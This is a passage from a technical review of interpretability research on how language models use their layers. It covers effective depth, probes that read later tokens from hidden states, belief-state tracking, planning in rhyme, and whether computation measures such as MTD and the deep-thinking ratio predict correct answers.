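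Later positions also have few opportunities to use what the top layers add. They can first use what layer 70 added through attention in layer 71, and they can never use what the last layer added. This should make the effect fade gradually towards the top, so it doesn't explain a sharp drop in the middle.

### Looking for deeper computation on harder problems

If models solve a problem in steps, problems with more steps should use more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

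d = (1·e_1 + 2·e_2 + … + L·e_L) / (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_L)

Here e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later positions. If four layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 2.0. If all four effects are equal, it is 2.5.

The score didn't rise with the difficulty of MATH competition problems, which have five levels, or with the number of reasoning steps (hops) needed to answer MQuAKE questions. Each level and hop count had 20 random examples.

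The test used only 100 MATH problems, so it could easily have missed a weak relationship. MiMo's MTD had a correlation of 0.179 with difficulty on the same dataset, and a correlation of that size would reach statistical significance less than half of the time in a sample of 100. The depth score also leaves out work that serves only the current token, because it measures only effects on later positions.

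However, evidence from single prompts agrees with the score. The researchers replaced the hidden state of one token at one layer with an uninformative average and checked whether the answer changed. In an arithmetic example in Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the hidden state of any of the numbers affected the answer until about the middle of the model and had little effect after that. If the model had worked through the calculation step by step, the numbers used in later steps should have continued to affect the answer in later layers.

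They also compared a shallow model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers, with a deep one, Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the deep model's hidden state from the shallow model's. The best matches had about the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the shallow model would correspond to layer 24 of the deep one. They infer that the deep model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers. This is a reasonable inference, but they tested only one pair of models because training the 1,344 maps took 80 GPU-days. Even where the match is good, the deep model could also be doing additional computation in the part of the hidden state that the map fails to predict.

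Some models behaved differently. In Qwen 3 32B, the late layers contributed more than the early ones, and the model seemed to start combining information from earlier positions only at about layer 40. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps of a calculation, and this was clearer when they learned to predict only the answers and not the questions. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of problem made little difference. Initial training may therefore matter more than any inability of transformers to use their depth.

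Additional layers also have some use. Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper models scored higher, even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for layer width.

### Effective depth across sizes, training and tasks

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned several of these measures into numbers. Effective depth is the layer at which a model appears to switch from building its prediction to refining it. They define it in three ways:

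- the layer where additions stop opposing the hidden state and start to reinforce it
- the layer where the KL divergence between the logit-lens prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the five most likely tokens first overlap with the final five by more than 0.3

They applied these to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For the base models on GSM8K, effective depth as a share of all layers was as follows:

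| Base model | Layers | Change of direction | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 28 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | 28 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

Hu and colleagues describe the share as stable across sizes, which is roughly true within each column, but the starting point of the refining differs between columns. In the 14B model, it begins at 65 percent of the layers by one measure and at 96 percent by another, so how much depth counts as unused depends heavily on the definition. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens versions are somewhat unstable. In one small model, the effective depth by the KL measure was layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

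Versions of these models trained on long written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 showed no consistent increase in effective depth compared with the originals. This suggests that they solve harder problems by writing more tokens rather than by using more layers per token.

Hu and colleagues compared effective depth on tasks of different difficulty, using HellaSwag, where a model completes everyday descriptions, GSM8K, and the AIME 2024 maths competition. They found it largely the same on all three. By the change-of-direction measure, however, it was greater on AIME than on HellaSwag in 7 of the 12 models and smaller in none, but those two tasks differ in much more than difficulty. Between GSM8K and AIME, which are both maths, it rose in three models, fell in four and stayed the same in five. The logit-lens measures showed no consistent increase from HellaSwag to AIME.

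### A task with one-token answers

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, object that both earlier papers defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. Because a written solution contains many easy tokens, averaging could hide a difference at the few hard ones.

The task uses short family stories in which each sentence gives one relation. A two-hop story says that Michael has a son, John, and that John has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to complete the statement "Elizabeth is Michael's". The answer is always a single token, so the model has to find it in one forward pass at the statement's last token. The stories have 2 to 10 hops, with 100 examples for each number of hops.

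With the logit lens, family words became readable about two-thirds of the way through the models. In most of the smaller models, they appeared at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In some of the larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on stories with fewer hops. This is limited evidence that larger models need less depth for easier questions. But a model that is often wrong on long stories has a flatter accuracy curve, which alone could make the rise seem later.

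A second method, causal patching, doesn't rely on any lens. The researchers took a story about brothers and sisters and changed one relation, for instance from "brother" to "father", so that the right answer changed too. They ran the model on the changed story and replaced the hidden state at one position and layer with the corresponding one from the original story. If this brought back the original answer, that hidden state contained the information that distinguishes the two stories.

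Patching the changed word works only until other positions have taken up its information. In longer stories it stopped working at earlier layers, which means the models began to combine information sooner. Patching the final position works once all the relevant information has arrived there. On average, this also happened at earlier layers in longer stories, but the researchers didn't find the same pattern in stories with more varied relations. These averages come from at most 30 stories per setting.

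Curth and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. When they updated all parameters, accuracy on harder stories rose at later layers, especially in the larger models. When they made only limited changes to the attention parameters, accuracy rose at the same depth for all stories, although patching showed that these models also used more layers to combine information in longer stories. The fully fine-tuned models lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. The researchers suggest that a general language model can't use all of its layers for one task, because some must do the processing that every text requires.

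### Thinking or polishing

Chen and colleagues take late settling as evidence of more thinking. Csordás and colleagues, and later Hu and colleagues, describe the late layers as refining a probability distribution. The two views may be compatible, because a token that settles in the last 15 percent of layers could be an exception to what the late layers usually do. Only 14 or 19 percent of tokens in Chen and colleagues' sample answers settled that late.

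The conversion to the output format could alone explain late settling, but fine polishing could not, because the threshold of 0.5 bits ignores small adjustments. Curth and colleagues found that the depth at which family words become readable differs a lot between model families, with Phi-4 earliest and Qwen 2.5 latest. They attribute this to differences in training, since the architectures are similar. A Qwen token could therefore settle late even if the model had computed the answer much earlier.

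Settling depth can also mislead when a model replaces a correct answer in later layers, as Phi-4-Reasoning did. On 10-hop stories, up to 50 percent of its provisional answers were right at intermediate layers, but only 10 percent of its final answers were. The final prediction was often a blank line to fill in, perhaps because the model was trained on a different prompt format. Settling depth would then record the layer where the prediction became the blank, long after the right answer had appeared.

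Gupta and colleagues, however, report that the second half of the model does more than refine the prediction on multiple-choice questions. The first half brings the permitted answers, such as A to D, into the top ranks, but the leading answer keeps changing in the second half. When they transferred hidden states from a sentiment task to a multiple-choice question, Pythia-6.9B could still answer with a letter if the state came from an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if it came from a later one. The model therefore settles the type of answer around the middle, but may choose between the options later.

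An experiment could distinguish the two readings by giving the model family stories with one-token answers and replacing the last 15 percent of layers, at the final position, with a single linear map. The map would be trained like a tuned lens, on ordinary text without such stories. A fixed linear map can convert a hidden state to the output format, but it can't do further reasoning that depends on the story. If the late layers only convert an answer the model has already reached to the output format, the model should still choose the same answers, even for tokens that settle late. If the late layers do some of the reasoning, the model should lose accuracy mainly on those tokens, and more on 10-hop stories than on 2-hop ones.

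Repeating the replacement at every layer and adding causal patching would show what happens before a token settles. Consider a model with 36 layers and a token that settles at layer 33:

| Patching the final position restores the answer from | The linear map gives the answer from | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 20 | Layer 20 | The answer was ready, and the later layers converted or polished it |
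| Layer 20 | Layer 33 | The facts had arrived, and the later layers combined them |
| Layer 32 | Layer 33 | The model was still collecting facts in the late layers |

Patching alone can't distinguish the first two cases, because the hidden state it transfers may contain either the answer or only the facts needed to find it. Tokens that settle early and have equally confident final predictions would serve as a comparison. The patching would take little compute, because it is done only at the final position. For a five-hop story in this model, patching once for each relation and layer takes 180 forward passes.

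## Predicting later outputs from a single hidden state

Multiple Token Divergence, the logit lens and settling depth all concern the prediction of the next token. They can miss work that a model does early for a token it will write much later, such as a running parity it updates while reading. To look for such work, researchers train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen piece of information from hidden states, to predict something the model hasn't written yet. (The prior in a PHi layer also looks ahead, but only to the next code.)

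### Record, probe, compare

Suppose a model reads "Madison Square Garden is located in" and continues with "New York City". A researcher records the hidden state at "in" after a certain layer, and does the same for thousands of other texts. The researcher labels each state with the token two positions later, which is "York" in this example, then trains a probe on some of the recordings to predict the label from the hidden state and tests it on the rest. The label can also be a property of the whole answer, such as its length or whether it is correct.

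High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that the model has already computed its later outputs, because those outputs are often easy to guess. A probe that can predict "New" can often predict "York" as well, and a prompt that asks for one word reveals the length of the answer. The probe's accuracy should therefore be compared with that of a baseline predictor given only the text or only the model's output probabilities.

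A hidden state can't contain information about the answer that the text lacks, because the model computes the state from the text. If the probe beats a text-only baseline of similar strength, the model has probably converted some of that information into a form that is easier to read, which is the computation researchers hope to detect.

### Future Lens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, found no earlier work on decoding tokens this far ahead from a single hidden state. They studied GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and tried to recover up to four tokens of its output from one state. They compared four methods:

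- a linear map from the hidden state to scores for every token in the vocabulary
- a linear map to the last layer's hidden state at the later position, which the model's own output matrix then decodes
- a transplant, in which the state replaces the one at the end of an unrelated, generic prompt and the model continues from there
- the same transplant into a learned prompt, made of ten vectors trained to bring out the later tokens

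They trained the linear maps on 100,000 positions from a large text collection and the learned prompts on 10,000 of these, and tested all methods on another 1,000. The table shows how often each method found the token after the next one from the state after layer 14, in percent:

| Last token read | Linear map to vocabulary | Linear map to hidden state | Generic prompt | Learned prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
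| Under 4 characters | 26.5 | 24.9 | 21.8 | 46.9 |
| 4 characters or more | 23.9 | 24.4 | 18.0 | 52.1 |

A bigram baseline, which predicts each token from the one before it using counts from 900,000 documents, reached 20.1 percent. The generic prompts did about as well as this baseline, the linear maps did slightly better, and the learned prompt scored more than twice as high.

However, the learned prompt had two advantages over the linear maps. The model received the correct next token as text before predicting the one after it, so it had "New" in its input when it had to produce "York". It also ran the transplanted state through all its remaining layers. If the state after layer 14 only identified Madison Square Garden, those layers could have retrieved the city. The result shows that the state is enough for the model to produce the later token, but not that the model had already computed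 that token when it formed the state. A stricter baseline would keep the learned prompt and the visible token but transplant an uninformative state.

The accuracies were probably also higher because Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. The learned prompt's accuracy was 26 percent where the model's confidence in its next token was below 30 percent, and 95 percent where it was above 90 percent. Very confident predictions often occur in set phrases and memorised passages, where the later tokens are easy to guess too.

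Perhaps the most interesting result is that accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer, while accuracy for later tokens peaked in the middle of the model. This fits the finding of Csordás and colleagues that skipping layers in the second half of a model hardly affects later positions. The late layers seem to adapt the state to predicting the next token and lose information about later ones.

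### Properties of a whole answer

Researchers later tested whether the hidden state at the end of a prompt can be used to predict properties of the whole answer. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou et al., 2025) trained probes on such states to predict the answer's length, the number of reasoning steps, the character a story would feature, the option chosen at the end of a multiple-choice answer, and whether the answer would be correct. It reports that simple probes can predict all of these to some extent. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes et al., 2025) used a probe to predict whether a written chain of reasoning would succeed. The probe worked before the model had generated any tokens, and it did better than a separate language model that read only the generated text.

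A probe may predict whether a model will answer correctly by detecting how hard the question is, rather than any work the model has done on the answer. If models usually fail at long multiplications and succeed at short ones, a probe that detects long numbers will predict errors well, even if the model has not yet done any multiplication. A fair baseline would therefore need to estimate difficulty from the question as accurately as a good classifier can.

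In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) show how much a strong baseline can matter. Their probes read states at the answer's own tokens, so they detect errors after the fact instead of predicting them. They tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks, one of recall and one of multiple-choice questions. In the recall task, the model had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a nonexistent number.

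Their baseline combined the answer itself, its length and format, its full text, the prompt, and confidence signals, including token probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. For the multiple-choice task, the full text was the text of the chosen option. Results are given as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

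| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden state alone | Both | Gain over baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The recall probe scored higher than the probes on the multiple-choice task but added less information. It added almost nothing, because Qwen's catalogue numbers alone were enough for an AUROC of 0.983. A paper that reported only the hidden-state column would therefore make the recall probe look like the greater success.

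The gain also depended on what the baseline included. Llama's responses tend to include an explanation of the choice, and adding the full response text to the baseline reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. When Li and colleagues instead removed the confidence signals from the baseline, the gain rose, but only because the baseline got worse. All four gains in the table are unlikely to be due to chance.

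A probe applied before the model starts answering needs a different baseline. The answer's text doesn't exist yet, so the baseline can use only the prompt and the probabilities for the first token. The model's confidence in the first token may be a good predictor of whether a one-word answer is right, but it is much less informative about a long answer, since many good answers begin with "The".

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

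Even if a probe beats every baseline, we still don't know why the hidden state contains information about later outputs. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something at the current position because it will be useful at later positions, even if it doesn't help predict the next token. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same features happen to be useful at later positions. For example, a feature indicating that a text is about New York helps predict the next word and most of the words after it.

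Ordinary training encourages both. When the model makes an error at position 40, the training signal flows back through attention to the hidden states at position 20 and can adjust the parameters so that position 20 computes something useful for position 40. Wu and colleagues remove this part of the signal in a method they call myopic training. Position 40 can still read the hidden states at position 20 and learn which of their contents to use, but its errors no longer affect how position 20 computes them. Training therefore doesn't reward position 20 for preparing anything for position 40. The increase in loss compared with ordinary training is the myopia gap. A large gap means the model depends on pre-caching to do well, while a small one is evidence for breadcrumbs.

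They first built a task that practically requires pre-caching. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch that is on with probability p. If the switch is off, it has to output x_n. If the switch is on, it has to output

sin(10·x_{n−1}) + sin(10·x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10·x_{n−10})

A two-layer model can compute the sine of each number at that number's position in the first layer, even though the sine is never useful there. At later positions, the model then only has to add up ten sines in the second layer. Otherwise, it would have to compute all ten sines from the raw numbers in one step.

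The models with ordinary training learned to compute the sines in advance. Probes found the sine of the current number after the first layer, and the sines of the ten previous numbers only after the second. With p = 0.3, the loss divided by p was 0.003 for ordinary training and 1.03 for myopic training. A model that always outputs zero gets 1.26. With p = 0.01, about 90 percent of the sines are never used, but the losses were still 0.096 for ordinary training and 1.10 for myopic training. So pre-caching can develop even when most of the precomputed values go unused.

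On natural text, the difference was much smaller. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens:

| Training | Next-token loss |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions reduces the loss by 2.05 nats in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. The myopic model therefore keeps about 94 percent of the benefit of context, even though its training does not reward preparing for later tokens. This favours the breadcrumbs hypothesis at this model size.

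The gap could be small even with a lot of pre-caching if pre-caching worsened current predictions nearly as much as it improved later ones. To check this, Wu and colleagues trained another model that read the ordinary model's earlier hidden states but was trained only to predict the current token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later predictions worsened the ordinary model's current ones by only about 0.02 nats.

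Wu and colleagues then repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters up, the gap grew with model size, and they conclude that larger models do some planning that small ones don't. This evidence is less direct because they continued training finished models, with or without the myopic restriction, since training the large ones from scratch would have taken too much data. Larger models may have had more pre-caching to unlearn or needed more training to adapt, and either would widen the gap.

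The sequences were also only 64 tokens long, so these experiments provide little evidence about how much a model prepares for the end of a long answer. Like MTD, the gap in nats doesn't measure the amount of computation.

### Tracking several possible futures

There is a theoretical reason to expect hidden states to contain information about later tokens, even in a model trained only to predict the next one. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen et al., 2024) explains it with a generator that repeatedly outputs a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. A reader who starts in the middle has to work out from the bits which of the three steps comes next, and the probabilities the reader gives to the steps are the belief state.

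If the sequence so far is "10", either the 1 was fixed and the 0 random, or the 1 was random and the 0 fixed. These are equally likely, so the next bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After "01", the next bit is the random one, so the probabilities are again equal. But if the next bit is 0 in both cases, the generator must then output 1 after "100" and 0 after "010". A predictor that treated "10" and "01" as the same because they give the same next-bit probabilities would have lost the information it needs one step later.

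A transformer could in principle avoid keeping the belief state, since attention lets it look back at the raw tokens. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory applies more clearly to recurrent networks, which must carry everything forward in one state. It therefore takes experiments to find out whether transformers keep belief states and whether a linear probe can read them.

They trained small transformers on the output of two generators and fitted a linear map from the hidden states to the correct belief states. The first generator has three states, and its possible beliefs form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. The map recovered this pattern from the last layer, even when they fitted it on 20 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

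The second generator outputs two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues found that the distances between the model's representations of these states closely matched the distances between the true belief states (R², the share of variance explained, was 0.95). They matched the distances between the next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). The model therefore kept distinctions between belief states that didn't affect the next-token probabilities.

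However, no single layer contained the full set of beliefs for this generator. The researchers recovered them only by joining the hidden states of all layers at a position. A probe on one layer, especially the last, could have missed information that the model kept.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended this to six open language models with up to about nine billion parameters and no special training. The models read 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models and had to infer its rules. On the last 5,000 positions, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of generators, the probes did better than any linear map from the correct next-token probabilities could, so those probabilities can't account for the result.

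These texts are still artificial strings of two or three letters. In ordinary English, nobody can write down the correct belief states, so there is no target to train the probe on. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) proposes a more realistic test that uses natural-looking text influenced by a hidden variable whose behaviour the researcher chooses.

### Probes that do the work themselves

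A probe can predict a quantity that the model never computed. For example, if a hidden state contains two numbers and the probe is a large network, the probe may learn to multiply them. Predicting the product correctly would then show only that the state contains both numbers. Linear probes are less prone to this, but a linear probe with thousands of inputs can still learn a great deal from its training labels.

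In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure a probe's ability to memorise labels. They gave each word a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Since the model can't have computed these labels, any success on this control task must come from the probe memorising them. The difference in accuracy between the real task and the control task indicates how much of the probe's success reflects the hidden states.

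For later outputs, one could assign each prompt topic a random answer length and see how well the probe learns these lengths. If it learns them nearly as well as the real lengths, it has probably learned to map each topic to a typical length.

Wu and colleagues chose a function that a linear probe can't compute from the raw input. The sine of ten times a random number has almost no correlation with the number itself. Their probe could recover the sine from the first layer, so the model must have computed it.

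In the work on belief states, changing the input was a more informative control than shuffling the labels. With shuffled or random beliefs, the R² was extremely low. Balcells and colleagues then gave the models sequences in which each letter depended only on the previous one, or on nothing at all, and tried to read out the beliefs that the full generator would imply for the last few letters. The R² was still surprisingly high for three of the four example generators, even though these sequences lacked the generators' longer patterns. For most generators, the R² was higher on the real sequences, and this difference is better evidence of belief tracking than an R² of 0.9 alone.

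### Present but unused

A model may also contain information that has no effect on what it writes. Interventions such as causal patching can test this. Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief encoded in the hidden states at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's next-token probabilities moved towards those that the new belief implied, but inserting a random belief didn't produce this shift. The replacement worked best in the last third of the layers. When the researchers made it in very early layers, later layers tended to restore the original prediction.

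This shows that the models use at least the part of the belief state that determines the next token. Balcells and colleagues point out that it is still unresolved whether the rest affects tokens further ahead. Their experiment is therefore not yet evidence of planning.

Evidence of planning requires showing that a change at one position alters a particular token several positions later. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports such an experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and those for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

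When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that ended in "green". The changes also affected the words before the last one, so the model was building the line towards its planned ending.

Breadcrumbs probably don't explain this result, because at the line break the model only has to predict the first word of the next line, and that line's last word has little influence on its first. But planning is unusually useful for rhyme, since a badly chosen line may leave no suitable word for the end. Ordinary prose rarely has such a constraint, and the small myopia gap in GPT-2 suggests that a model of that size gains little from planning there. The experiment also doesn't measure how much computation the plan took. Finding "rabbit" as a rhyme for "grab it" may require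 only a quick lookup, even though the result determines the whole line.

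## Whether more measured computation goes with correct answers

If PHi loss, MTD and the deep-thinking ratio measure useful computation, one might expect a model's correct solutions to score higher than its wrong ones. The published results don't agree on this:

| | PHi loss | MTD | Deep-thinking ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Llama 3.2 3B | MiMo-7B, Mistral 7B | Eight variants of GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 |
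| Problems | GSM8K, MATH | GSM8K, MATH | AIME 2024 and 2025, HMMT 2025, GPQA-Diamond |
| Test | Pairs of one right and one wrong solution | Pairs of one right and one wrong solution | Accuracy in five bins |
| Score of correct solutions | Higher | Lower | Higher |

HMMT is another maths competition for school students, and GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

### Higher PHi loss in Llama's correct solutions

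Herrmann and colleagues had Llama 3.2 3B write several solutions to each GSM8K question and formed random pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same question. Choosing the solution with the higher PHi loss found the correct one more often than the 50% expected from guessing, although the paper shows by how much only in graphs. The result was similar on MATH. Because both solutions in a pair answer the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain these results. Herrmann and colleagues had chosen where to place the PHi layer using other texts, so this test avoids the circularity of the comparison between literature, code and licences.

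Choosing the solution with the lower next-token loss was right in 71 percent of pairs on GSM8K but only about 52 percent on MATH. The GSM8K result for choosing by higher PHi loss is surprising because the two losses generally rise together, so this choice should favour wrong solutions. If the solution with the higher next-token loss also had the higher PHi loss in 60 percent of pairs, and PHi loss had no other connection with correctness, choosing by higher PHi loss would be right in 0.71 × 0.4 + 0.29 × 0.6, or 46 percent, of GSM8K pairs. A result above 50 percent therefore suggests that PHi loss contains some information about correctness that next-token loss doesn't. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that a good solution is both coherent and interesting.

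The correct solution also had the higher PHi loss more often than not on "counterintuitive" questions, where the solution with the lower next-token loss is wrong. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because these questions were selected so that the correct solution has the higher next-token loss. Under the assumptions above, choosing the solution with the higher PHi loss would be right 60 percent of the time even though PHi loss adds no information beyond next-token loss.

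The MATH results by difficulty are more informative. Among counterintuitive questions, high PHi loss was associated with correct answers on the hard ones but not on the easy ones. Herrmann and colleagues tentatively suggest that hard problems often have a tempting but overly simple solution, which the model has to do more work to avoid, while errors on easy problems may come from wrong facts or misconceptions that more computation wouldn't fix. The difference between hard and easy questions could also arise if the two losses were more closely related on hard problems.

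### Lower MTD in MiMo's correct solutions

In their later paper, Herrmann and colleagues repeated the test with MTD, using ten solutions per MATH problem from MiMo-7B. They also tested Mistral 7B with its three sizes of prediction head. The table shows how often each rule found the correct solution, in percent:

| Rule | MiMo, MATH | MiMo, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH | Mistral, GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
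| Lower next-token loss | 73.3 | 72.2 | 59.1 | 64.9 |
| Lower MTD | 67.1 | 66.0 | 57.2 to 57.8 | 59.2 to 61.8 |
| Both lower | 80.4 | 75.5 | 62.7 to 63.0 | 69.9 to 71.4 |

The last row covers only the pairs where both rules choose the same solution. Correct solutions have lower MTD in the paper's abstract, main text and table of results. One figure caption has this reversed, almost certainly by mistake.

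The three percentages for MiMo on MATH imply that the two rules agreed on about two-thirds of the pairs, and the solution they agreed on was right 80 percent of the time. In the other third, the solution with the lower next-token loss was right about 59 percent of the time, and the one with the lower MTD about 41 percent. Next-token loss is therefore still the better basis for choosing between two solutions when the rules disagree. MTD mainly helps to judge how reliable that choice is.

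MTD is higher on harder problems, where models make more mistakes. Comparing all correct solutions with all wrong ones would therefore show higher MTD for the wrong ones, even if MTD were unrelated to correctness on any single problem. Comparing correct and wrong solutions to the same problem avoids this.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, report a similar pattern for disagreement between two complete language models. They ran both models over the same written solution and counted the tokens where the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions exceeded a threshold. Accuracy fell almost steadily as the count rose. They converted the count into a confidence score that falls linearly from 95 percent at zero such tokens to 5 percent at ten or more. Across eight models and four maths benchmarks, this score differed from actual accuracy by 13.0 percentage points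 on average, compared with 32.7 to 42.4 points for standard scores based on the probabilities of all tokens.

This supports the MTD result only loosely. The models have more chances to disagree in longer solutions, and harder problems tend to have longer solutions. The count could therefore predict errors mostly because it is higher on hard problems.

### Correlations over five bins

Chen and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each question from each of the eight model variants. They sorted the answers by deep-thinking ratio into five bins of equal size, calculated the accuracy in each bin, and correlated the five accuracies with the ratio. The average correlation over the 32 combinations of model and benchmark was 0.687. The average correlation with accuracy was 0.605 for self-certainty (a measure of how far the model's predictions are from giving every token the same probability) and −0.594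 for the number of tokens.

The deep-thinking ratio correlated negatively with accuracy in two of the 32 combinations, both on AIME 2024: Qwen3-30B-Thinking (−0.657) and GPT-OSS-20B at its medium reasoning level (−0.192). But preferring short answers would have done almost as well, since shortness correlated positively with accuracy in 29 of the 32.

These correlations can't be compared with the much smaller ones for PHi loss and MTD, because averaging within bins removes most of the variation between individual answers. Suppose accuracy is 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 percent in five evenly spaced bins. The correlation over the bins is a perfect 1, but the correlation between bin and correctness over individual answers is only 0.14. Given one right and one wrong answer, picking the one from the higher bin as the right one, and guessing when both are from the same bin, would succeed 58 percent of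 the time, compared with 67 percent for MTD in MiMo. If accuracy rose only from 49 to 51 percent in equal steps, the correlation over the bins would still be 1.

Each correlation also uses only five points, so it has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, and only 12 of the 32 do. The consistency across combinations is better evidence than any single correlation, though the combinations share questions and models.

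### Whether the bins mix easy and hard questions

Chen and colleagues say their binning follows *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), which studied whether longer reasoning makes answers worse. Gema and colleagues sampled five answers per question, ranked them by length within each question, and averaged accuracy over all the shortest answers, then all the second-shortest, and so on. Each rank contains one answer to every question, so question difficulty is the same across ranks.

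Chen and colleagues don't say whether they also ranked answers within each question. They divided the sampled sequences into bins by their ratio, which could mean that they first pooled the answers to all questions. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each model's pool would contain 750 answers, and each bin 150. If answers to easy questions tend to have high ratios, they would fill the top bins.

Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 90 percent of the time with ratios around 0.19, and a hard one 10 percent of the time with ratios around 0.14. The pooled bins will show a strong positive correlation even if right and wrong answers to the same question have the same ratios. If the hard question had the higher ratios, the correlation would be negative, and could hide a real benefit within each question. Pooling might therefore explain some of the positive correlations as well as the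 two negative ones. Publishing the correlations within questions would show whether it does.

### Length and the choice of distance

A deep-thinking ratio could also predict correctness because correct answers are shorter. Of the two sample answers from GPT-OSS-120B, the one with a ratio of 13.9 percent was wrong and 27,724 tokens long, while the one with a ratio of 19.0 percent was right and 3,725 tokens long. If computation is measured by the total number of deep-thinking tokens instead of the ratio, the model did more than five times as much on the wrong answer (about 3,850 tokens, compared with about 710). Chen and colleagues compare the ratio with length but don't test whether it still predicts correctness among answers of similar length.

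The result also depends on how Chen and colleagues measure the distance between the provisional and final predictions. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning on AIME 2025, the correlation was 0.869 with Jensen–Shannon divergence and −0.698 with KL divergence. On HMMT, it was 0.895 with Jensen–Shannon and 0.409 with KL. They attribute the differences to numerical instability in KL divergence.

The threshold may matter too. It was kept at 0.5, which is stricter under KL divergence than under Jensen–Shannon divergence. If the final prediction gives one token all the probability, the provisional prediction must give that token about 61 percent (with KL in nats) or 71 percent (in bits) to count as settled, compared with 29 percent under Jensen–Shannon. Lowering the Jensen–Shannon threshold to 0.25 raises the requirement to about 58 percent, and in a test with GPT-OSS-20B this also weakened the link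 with accuracy. So the positive result may depend on a loose definition of settling.

### Think@n

Chen and colleagues also use the ratio to reduce the cost of majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and the most common answer wins. Their method, Think@n, starts 48 answers, estimates each one's ratio from its first 50 tokens, and finishes only the half with the highest ratios. The vote then uses those 24 answers. Accuracy in percent was as follows:

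| Benchmark | GPT-OSS-120B, all 48 | GPT-OSS-120B, Think@n | Qwen3-4B, all 48 | Qwen3-4B, Think@n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 92.7 | 94.7 | 86.7 | 90.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 66.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.8 | 74.7 | 67.8 | 69.7 |

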